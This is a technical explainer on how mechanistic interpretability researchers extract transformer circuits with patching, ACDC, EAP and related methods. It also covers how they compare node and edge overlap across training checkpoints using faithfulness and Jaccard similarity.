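# Node similarity and edge similarity as measures of how stable a model's circuits are across training checkpoints

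## Circuits, checkpoints and the question of whether a mechanism has changed

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure a trained neural network carries out by studying its weights and internal activations. One of the main things they study is the circuit, a small part of a network's computation that accounts for its behavior on one narrow task. Most researchers extract a circuit from a single finished model, but some now extract circuits for the same task from many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout training, and compare them. They can compare the circuits' components or the connections between those components, and the two comparisons sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether anything has changed.

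### The model as a graph

The models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, with a higher logit meaning a higher probability.

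Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately, using a large set of simple units called neurons.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how these parts fit together in a way that much circuit research has since adopted. Every component takes its input from a running vector called the residual stream ("reads from" it) and adds its output back ("writes to" it). The stream itself does no processing. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Heads in the same layer add to it independently.

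Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between has cancelled it. Any earlier component can therefore connect to any later one. In the resulting computational graph, the nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and there is an edge wherever one node can read what an earlier node wrote. Each edge is one term in the sum that the later node reads, rather than a separate connection in the code, and the weights of both nodes determine how much of that term gets through.

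The graph has many more edges than nodes. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in interpretability research, has 156 components: 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, spread evenly over 12 layers. It has roughly 11,600 edges, counting one for each pair of components where the output of one can feed into the other, plus the edges from the input and to the output. Two circuits drawn from this graph can therefore differ in far more ways in their edges than in their nodes.

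### Indirect object identification

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a set of inputs, the expected outputs, and a continuous score for how well the model does. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The model receives a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

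To find out which components produce that score, researchers need a second input for comparison. The original sentence is the clean input. The corrupted input is a near-copy that changes the answer: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" should end in "John". With such a pair one can do patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean input and note the logit difference.
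2. Run it on the corrupted input and save the internal activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but overwrite one component's output with the output saved from the corrupted run, and see how far the logit difference falls.

If patching a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run makes the model much worse at giving the right answer, the component carried something the model needed to tell the two sentences apart. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one can show which components restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two experiments can identify different components. If the answer depends on two heads that must both work, breaking either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either head is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but breaking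 one does no visible damage.

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. For example, a head that tracks whether the sentence is in English behaves the same in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The choice of corrupted input therefore partly defines what one is looking for. In the pair above, each sentence still repeats a name. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names in their corrupted sentences, which also removes the repetition.

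Ablation, a cruder method related to patching, disables a component by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages. The noise may arise because later components depend on the typical output of earlier ones as a kind of constant.

All of this acts on nodes. When one patches a head, every later component reads the altered output. Path patching alters what only one later component reads from the head, so it tests an edge. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that give the same results when whole components are patched but that path patching can separate. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B also reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. So one can have the right list of components and still not know how they work together.

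### What a circuit is, and when it is faithful

A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges, that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on the task when everything else is disabled. Researchers have several algorithms for choosing the subgraph, but the check afterwards is much the same. One runs the model on clean inputs, feeds corrupted or averaged activations through everything outside the circuit, and measures the score. Faithfulness is how close this score comes to that of the full model. If F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's, one common way to write it is

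$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)}$$

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small consists of 26 attention heads. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which makes it 87% faithful. They also found that the circuit works by identifying the names in a sentence, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that remains. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, and others pass that information to a last group, the name movers. These copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output, and the information they receive makes them mostly avoid the repeated one.

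That last sentence describes the *algorithm*, which is different from the circuit. The circuit is a subgraph, a list of heads and connections. The algorithm is an interpretation that people form by studying what each head attends to and what it writes, and support with further experiments. An automated extraction method returns only the list.

A highly faithful circuit can also be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that are normally idle in this role took over the copying. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to give the answer. Each circuit passes the faithfulness test on its own, so two people studying the model could find circuits with no components in common. A difference between two circuits therefore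 does not necessarily mean that the model has changed.

### Why compare checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models for studies of this kind, with 154 checkpoints for each model. These run from before the first training step to step 143,000, when the model has been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

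Tigges and colleagues give the practical reason for studying more than the final checkpoint. Nearly all circuit research examines a model once, at the end of pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), but the models people use are often trained further or fine-tuned for particular purposes. If circuits change a great deal as training continues, an analysis of one checkpoint may be out of date by the time anybody relies on it. There is also a scientific reason, which is that the final checkpoint may not show how a circuit developed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that Pythia models do worse than chance on the IOI task early in training before they recover, and its experiments suggest that a mature circuit can conceal an earlier and quite different arrangement.

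Lists of heads and edges from two checkpoints of the same training run can be compared name by name, because head 2 of layer 4, for example, is the same set of parameters at every checkpoint, only further trained. This does not hold for separately trained models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 2 of layer 4 to do the same job in two models that started from different random weights. Even within one run, it is harder to infer from the comparison whether the mechanism has changed.

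### Three meanings of "the mechanism is stable"

Saying that a model's mechanism stayed the same between two checkpoints could mean that the same components take part, that the same connections are in use, or that the model carries out the same algorithm. (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses "circuit stability" for a separate topic, whether one fixed model uses the same circuit across different groups of inputs.) Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false, as a small invented model shows.

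Suppose the model solves IOI sentences with three heads, A, B and C, in successive layers. Head A marks one of the names, head B passes the mark on to C, and C copies an unmarked name to the output. At the first checkpoint, A marks the name that occurs twice. Marking the name mentioned last would work just as well on these sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", both rules mark John. The table shows the first checkpoint and five possibilities for a later one. It leaves out edges from the input, and the model gets every IOI sentence right in all six rows.

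| Checkpoint | Heads | Connections | Name the model discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A→B, B→C, C→output | the one that occurs twice |
| Rewired | A, B, C | A→C, B→output, C→output | the one that occurs twice |
| Rewired, new rule | A, B, C | A→C, B→output, C→output | the one mentioned last |
| New rule only | A, B, C | A→B, B→C, C→output | the one mentioned last |
| New heads, new rule | D, E, F | D→E, E→F, F→output | the one mentioned last |
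| New heads, shorter chain | D, E | D→E, E→output | the one that occurs twice |

In the rewired models, C reads the mark directly from A, while B reads from the input and lowers the discarded name's score at the output. If the rule has changed too, the model shares only its components and the edge from C to the output with its earlier checkpoint. If the model uses new heads in a shorter chain, only the algorithm stays the same.

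An edge is identified by the two nodes it connects, so two circuits with exactly the same edges must also have the same connected nodes. The pattern of connections, however, can persist when the nodes change. Heads D, E and F form the same kind of chain that A, B and C did, and Trott lists this relational similarity as one of several ways two circuits can correspond. Comparing the edges by name would still give zero overlap.

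The row with only a new rule is perhaps the most troubling for these measures. Node overlap and edge overlap would both be perfect because every head and connection is where it was, yet the model now does something else because the weights inside head A have changed. Detecting the change requires inputs on which the two rules give different answers. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small some passages that happen to meet this requirement, in which both names occur twice. The opening sentence names John and Mary, an added one mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), and in the last John hands something over. Discarding the last-mentioned name would still work here, but discarding repeated names would not. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated John instead, performance did not suffer. So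 GPT-2 small does depend on detecting repetition, though evidently not on that alone, since it still got most of the harder passages right.

Whether two networks, or two checkpoints, use the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some networks treat each number as an angle and add the angles, while others use a procedure different enough to have its own name. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

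Real models show some of these combinations. Tigges and colleagues found that some heads in the Pythia models stopped performing their roles and other heads took over, while the steps of the IOI algorithm stayed the same. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits before and after fine-tuning on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks, and reported that the nodes stayed largely the same while the edges changed significantly.

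Node similarity measures the overlap between two circuits' components, and edge similarity measures the overlap between their connections. If node similarity is high and edge similarity is low, the model may have rewired the same heads to do either the same job or a different one. These two cases can have identical lists of nodes and edges, so the scores can't distinguish them. It is also possible that nothing relevant changed, and that the extraction method returned a different one of several equally faithful circuits at each checkpoint. The method of comparison can matter as much as the model. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found high overlap between two checkpoints' attention heads and low overlap between groups of their connections, but much of the agreement between heads disappeared when they broke ties between equally scored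 heads at random.

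## How circuits are extracted, and which choices decide their nodes and edges

An extraction method takes a model and a set of paired clean and corrupted inputs, and returns a list of edges. The researcher decides how finely to divide the model into nodes and edges, how to estimate what each edge contributes, how many edges to keep, and what to feed through the others. People who compare checkpoints usually make the same choices for every checkpoint. Even then, the choices matter, because some of them let a tiny change in the model visibly change the list.

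### Drawing the graph

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which the researcher defines the graph before any patching. The nodes can be whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or a separate copy of each component for every token position.

Researchers can also choose whether to connect an earlier component to an attention head with one edge or with three, one each into the head's query, key and value. The head forms a query at the current token and a key at each token it could attend to, and the match between the two sets the attention weight. It also forms a value at each token, which is the information it moves.

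Suppose the output of head A affects where head C attends at one checkpoint, and affects the content that C copies at a later one. A graph with separate edges for C's query, key and value inputs would show one edge lost and another gained, while a graph with a single edge per pair of heads would show no change.

The split also changes how many edges there are. In GPT-2 small, the components of layer $l$ (counting from 0) can read from $1 + 13l$ sources, namely the input embedding and the 12 heads and one MLP block of each earlier layer. With the split, the layer's 12 heads read each source three times, which makes $36(1 + 13l)$ edges. The MLP block runs after the heads in its own layer, so it reads those 12 as well. The output reads all 157 sources. The total is

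$$\sum_{l=0}^{11}\Big[36(1+13l) + (13+13l)\Big] + 157 = 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491$$

which is the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give for this model.

Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, and its attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so an MLP block doesn't receive input from the heads in its own layer. Counting layers from 0, every component in layer $l$ has $1 + 17l$ possible sources, which are the embedding and the 17 components of each earlier layer. These add up to 4,716 over the 24 layers. If each head has a single input, each layer has 17 inputs, and the output adds 409 edges, for a total of $17 \times 4{,}716 + 409 = 80{,}581$ edges. If each head's input is split into query, key and value, each layer has $3 \times 16 + 1 = 49$ inputs, and the total rises to 231,493 edges.

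| Model | Heads and MLP blocks | Edges, one input per head | Edges, separate query, key and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 156 | 11,611 | 32,491 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 408 | 80,581 | 231,493 |

Both ways of drawing the graph give the same number of nodes, but a circuit with 5% of Pythia-1.4b's edges has about 4,030 edges in one and 11,570 in the other. Edge overlaps from studies that drew the graph differently therefore aren't directly comparable.

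### Removing edges one at a time: ACDC

Conmy and colleagues wrote ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) to automate the patching that researchers had previously done by hand. It judges a candidate circuit by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

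1. Take the whole graph as the candidate circuit, run the model on the corrupted inputs and store every activation.
2. Starting at the output node, pick one incoming edge, replace what it carries with the stored corrupted activation, and measure the KL divergence again.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node towards the input, until no nodes are left.

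In symbols, with $G$ the full model, $H$ the current candidate and $e$ the edge under test, ACDC deletes $e$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The threshold limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, a hundred deletions that each add 0.005 bring the circuit's divergence to 0.5.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which ones it keeps. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes necessary. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and they report one case in which the order affected their results. A fixed order treats every checkpoint alike, but which edge survives still depends partly on the arbitrary numbering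 of heads.

The Greater-Than task requires GPT-2 small to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC did less well on IOI. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

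ACDC is also slow, since it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. With separate query, key and value inputs, it would need 231,493 passes over the task data for each checkpoint of Pythia-1.4b, or more than 35 million for all 154 checkpoints.

### Scoring every edge at once: EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates the effect of patching each edge without doing the patching. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as one nudges an activation. Training already computes gradients, so they are cheap to get. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ the score is

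$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean input $s$. The loss can be the logit difference with its sign reversed. Because the input of $v$ is a sum, corrupting the edge shifts that input by exactly $z'_u - z_u$, and the dot product predicts how much the loss will move if the slope stays constant.

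Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge in the graph. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that edges that work against the right answer can also rank highly, and keeps the top ones.

The slope usually doesn't stay constant. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's estimates and the measured effects of patching ($R^2$ = 0.27). Yet EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is odd, because EAP only approximates the quantity that ACDC measures. Hand-found circuits also contain mistakes, as Syed and colleagues note, so agreement with them is only moderate evidence that a method is right.

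EAP fails badly where the loss is flat around the clean input. If a model assigns very high probability to its answer, a small change may barely affect the loss even though full corruption would change the answer, and EAP then scores an important edge near zero. In the extreme case of KL divergence, every score is zero because the loss is at its minimum at the clean input, where every gradient is zero.

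Hanna and colleagues fixed this by measuring the slope at several points. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean inputs in $m$ steps, computes the gradient at each blend and averages:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and $z_v$ is the input of $v$. Hanna and colleagues recommend $m = 5$.

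To work out one edge by hand, pretend that activations have two numbers each instead of GPT-2 small's 768. Head A outputs (2, 1) on the clean input and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, so the difference is (−2, 1). The invented gradients at the input of head C are:

| Step | Share of clean input | Gradient at C | Dot product with (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | (−0.80, 0.20) | 1.80 |
| 2 | 40% | (−0.70, 0.10) | 1.50 |
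| 3 | 60% | (−0.40, 0.10) | 0.90 |
| 4 | 80% | (−0.18, 0.09) | 0.45 |
| 5 | 100% | (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.05 |

The average gradient is (−0.42, 0.10), and its dot product with (−2, 1) is 0.84 + 0.10 = 0.94, so EAP-IG predicts that corrupting this edge will lower the logit difference by 0.94. EAP uses only the gradient on the clean input (the last row) and predicts 0.05. If the cut-off is between 0.05 and 0.94, EAP-IG keeps the edge and EAP drops it, so the two methods return different circuits from the same weights.

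Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is"), EAP's circuits were useless until they reached 1,000 edges, largely because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

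The name EAP-IG covers more than one procedure. A variant blends activations inside the network instead of input embeddings, so it needs separate passes for each layer. In their study of fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues cite Hanna and colleagues but write the formula with blended activations. Anyone reproducing a checkpoint comparison needs to know which version the code runs.

### Learned masks, and how the methods compare

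A third approach uses training to learn which edges to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) freezes the model's weights and gives every edge a mask, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the masks towards a sparse graph whose output stays close to the full model's. The method then keeps the edges whose masks exceed a threshold, such as 0.5. Because the masks train together, an edge's mask can depend on which other edges survive, whereas EAP scores each edge separately. This method needs a training run for each circuit and more GPU memory.

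*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two approaches by using EAP scores to discard most of the graph and then training masks on what is left. The first step must not discard too much, because some heads that matter to IOI get low scores on their own, including those that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

The main attempt to rank these methods on equal terms is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. It covers four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four main models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method must supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit the benchmark computes

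$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Two summary scores follow from the curve of $f$ against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and lower is better. A circuit that does the task better than the full model, say with $f = 1.3$, raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.3 in the second. CMD is thus closer to what a comparison of mechanisms needs, since it asks for the same behaviour as the model rather than the best behaviour.

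Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did best. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs has the best average, with other attribution methods close behind. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a later 2025 competition on the same benchmark, reports that it topped the leaderboard on both scores with a mixture of edge pruning and three EAP-based methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a newer attribution method, RelP, on the benchmark with Llama 3.1.

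These rankings have limits for anyone studying checkpoints. Both scores integrate over the share of edges kept, so circuits with at most 5% of the edges, the sizes people usually study, make up only about a twentieth of the total. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding components with negative effects, because including them in a circuit lowers $f$. Neither score measures whether a method returns the same edges each time, so a method could do very well on MIB by finding a different, equally good circuit on every run.

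Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library that makes it easy to try several extraction methods on one task. It has thirteen algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and the recommended default, EAP-IG. They have tested six on several model families and the other seven only on GPT-2 with IOI. The library stores every method's results in a common record of node or neuron scores. That format suits comparing nodes or neurons, but comparing edges also requires edge scores.

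### From scores to a circuit

Scores rank the edges but don't determine how many belong in the circuit. Researchers choose the cutoff in three ways, and only one of them keeps circuits the same size across checkpoints.

One can keep a fixed share of the edges. Wang and colleagues keep 5% at every checkpoint, more than the 1–2% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, because their tasks are harder and their model is larger. Under this rule, an edge can enter the circuit only if another leaves. The circuit therefore can't grow if the model comes to spread its computation over more edges, and it will include edges that barely matter if the computation becomes concentrated in fewer.

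One can instead take the smallest circuit that reaches a performance target. To compare circuits for different tasks, Hanna and colleagues tried circuits of 100, 200, 300 edges and so on, and used the smallest they found with at least 85% faithfulness. Size then gives information about how many edges the behavior needs, but it can also jump. With those steps, a checkpoint whose 200-edge circuit reaches 85.1% would get 200 edges, and one whose 200-edge circuit reaches 84.9% would get 300.

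The remaining option is to keep every edge that scores above a threshold, as ACDC does with τ. The circuit's size then depends on the scale of the scores. If further training makes a model twice as confident and doubles every score, more edges clear the threshold even though their order hasn't changed. A percentile avoids this because it keeps a fixed share of the edges. Wang and colleagues' "dynamic threshold" is the 95th percentile of edge scores, so it keeps the top 5% of whatever set of edges it is applied to.

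| Rule | What it holds constant | Can size vary between checkpoints? | Effect of doubling every attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Number of edges | No, except through clean-up | None |
| Smallest circuit reaching a target | Minimum faithfulness | Yes | None on the order of edges; measured performance sets the size |
| Score threshold | Minimum score | Yes | More edges get in |

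In the clean-up step in the table, Hanna and colleagues delete nodes with no incoming edge in the circuit, which receive only corrupted input, and nodes with no outgoing edge, which affect nothing. They also delete those nodes' edges. On subject-verb agreement, this cut EAP's 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges and EAP-IG's to 916, and it removed EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits entirely. To lose fewer edges this way, Hanna and colleagues build circuits greedily from the output, always adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already present. Each choice therefore depends on earlier ones, because an edge can be added only after the node it feeds.

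All three rules turn a continuous score into a yes or a no, and edges close to the line can switch sides for almost no reason. Take a circuit of five edges among three heads, at two checkpoints:

| Edge | Score at checkpoint 1 | Score at checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| input→A | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| C→output | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| A→C | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| input→B | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| B→C | 0.051 | 0.049 |
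| B→output | 0.049 | 0.051 |

If one keeps the top five edges, or every edge above 0.05, the circuit contains B→C at checkpoint 1 and B→output at checkpoint 2. Head B sends information to both C and the output at both checkpoints, but a change of 0.002 in two scores makes it look as if B switched from one to the other.

A real circuit has hundreds or thousands of edges, and many may score near the cutoff for selection. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out that this selection step can turn small fluctuations in scores into large structural differences, and they find that circuits extracted from the same unchanged model do vary in this way.

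Through all of this, the heads in the example stayed the same, A, B and C. Researchers who extract edges usually derive the nodes afterwards, including any node that a selected edge touches. After clean-up, a node needs at least one incoming edge and one outgoing edge. A head in the seventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has 237 possible incoming edges and 187 possible outgoing ones when the graph splits queries, keys and values. All but one on each side could change, and the head would still count as the same node. So when researchers find more change in the edges than in the nodes, it is partly because of how they derive the nodes.

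Some methods instead score nodes and then include every edge between two selected nodes, so including or excluding one borderline head adds or removes many edges. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), MIB similarly counts a selected node as all of its outgoing edges when it measures circuit size. Under this convention, the head in the seventh layer would count as 187 edges, whereas an edge-based method could include it with two.

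### What replaces the missing edges

Extracting a circuit and testing it both require choosing whether to send zeros, averages or corrupted activations through the edges outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that this choice helps determine which edges belong in the circuit.

Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose workings they know exactly because a compiler produced its weights from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position in the sequence. Position information is the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with its value on a corrupted input doesn't affect the output. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information and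 makes the output wrong. The edge therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation.

Both answers are valid because they differ on whether working out positions is part of the task. Conmy and colleagues had tested three extraction methods on this model and another like it. They used corrupted inputs to find the circuits but zeros to define the correct ones, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used corrupted inputs for both steps and applied every method to edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

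They also retested the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the one with a faithfulness of 87%. Its discoverers had ablated whole nodes, replaced them with averages, and specified the token positions at which each node belonged to the circuit. Miller and colleagues varied all three choices:

- Ablating edges rather than nodes gave substantially higher scores. Edge ablation at the specified positions is the closest match to the original hypothesis, and there the median was well above 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.
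- Corrupted activations gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only outside the specified ones, lowered the scores.

Some combinations fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Averaging the logit differences before taking the percentage gave a much lower figure than averaging the percentages for individual sentences.

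The scores behind the 87% also vary widely between sentences. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers ran to tens of thousands of percent. The outliers may occur because the score is a ratio, which can become extreme when its denominator is close to zero. Scores could be this unstable across an entire checkpoint early in training, when the model barely prefers the right name and there is almost no logit difference for a circuit to recover. A rule that selects the smallest circuit scoring above 85% would then give unreliable results.

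Measured faithfulness also depends on the formula. Miller and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the model's, so faithfulness can exceed 100%. The formula given earlier, which Wang and colleagues use for fine-tuning, ignores whether the circuit scores above or below the model. If one checkpoint's circuit reaches 120% of the model's score and another's reaches 80%, both count as 80% faithful.

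Later work has adopted parts of this criticism. MIB specifies the corrupted partner of every input, so that everyone tests the same contrast, and reports CPR and CMD separately because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both. Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues as a reason CircuitKIT reports six diagnostics instead of one score. Makou and colleagues show that a circuit can look far more accurate if the test leaves all the outgoing edges of its source nodes intact instead of only the selected ones.

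Using the same ablation at every checkpoint removes one source of false differences, but the circuits still depend on the ablation. Patching misses connections that carry the same information on the clean and corrupted sentences, so training could create or remove such a connection without changing the node list or the edge list.

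## What node overlap and edge overlap measure

Extraction gives each checkpoint a list of nodes and a list of edges. The usual way to compare two such lists is Jaccard similarity, also known as intersection over union (IoU). One counts the items that appear on both lists and divides by the number that appear on at least one. If two circuits have node sets $N_1$ and $N_2$ and edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, then

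$$J_N = \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}, \qquad J_E = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

where $J_N$ is node similarity and $J_E$ is edge similarity. Both run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists).

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares circuits across tasks where a language model rates text, calls edge IoU the stricter measure and node IoU the coarser one. Edge IoU is stricter in the sense that identical edges guarantee identical nodes but not the reverse. However, edge similarity is not necessarily lower than node similarity, and a gap between the two doesn't by itself mean that training has rewired the model.

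### Reading a Jaccard value

Jaccard similarity is lower than the share of items two circuits have in common, unless they are identical or completely different. Suppose two circuits have $n$ edges each, and the second has replaced a fraction $r$ of the first one's edges. They share $(1-r)n$ edges and together contain $(1+r)n$, so

$$J = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

| Share of edges replaced | 5% | 10% | 20% | One third | 50% |
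|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A similarity of 0.5 thus means that two-thirds of the circuit is still there.

Some studies report the shared proportion instead. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the IOI circuit with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which the model names the color of an object mentioned earlier. According to Makou and colleagues, it found that the two circuits share about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. If the two sets of heads are the same size, that is a Jaccard similarity of 0.64. The 2023 paper also cautions against treating such numbers as exact, because researchers have no well-defined criterion for whether a component belongs to a circuit.

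When two circuits differ in size, Jaccard similarity can't reach 1. If the smaller has $m$ edges and the larger has $M$, they share at most $m$ edges and together contain at least $M$, so

$$J \le \frac{m}{M}$$

This matters for extraction rules that let the size vary. If a checkpoint's circuit jumps from 200 to 300 edges because it just missed a performance target, edge similarity can be at most 0.67, even if all 200 original edges remain. When Makou and colleagues moved ACDC's threshold one step either side of their chosen value for Pythia-1.4b, the circuit had 3,770 edges at the looser setting and 1,197 at the stricter one. Both circuits come from the same weights and task, but their edge similarity can't exceed 0.32.

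Directed containment separates growth from replacement. It is the share of one circuit that also appears in the other:

$$C(1 \to 2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1|}$$

If all 200 edges of an early circuit remain in a later circuit of 300 edges, the containment of the early circuit in the later one is 1, and the containment of the later circuit in the early one is 0.67. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which compares circuits for editing strings of symbols, reports the share of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger one. This share was around 0.60 for the tasks of reversing, swapping and shifting, while the Jaccard similarities were between 0.36 and 0.42. Most of that difference is due to the formulas, since even two circuits of the same size with a share of 0.60 would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.43.

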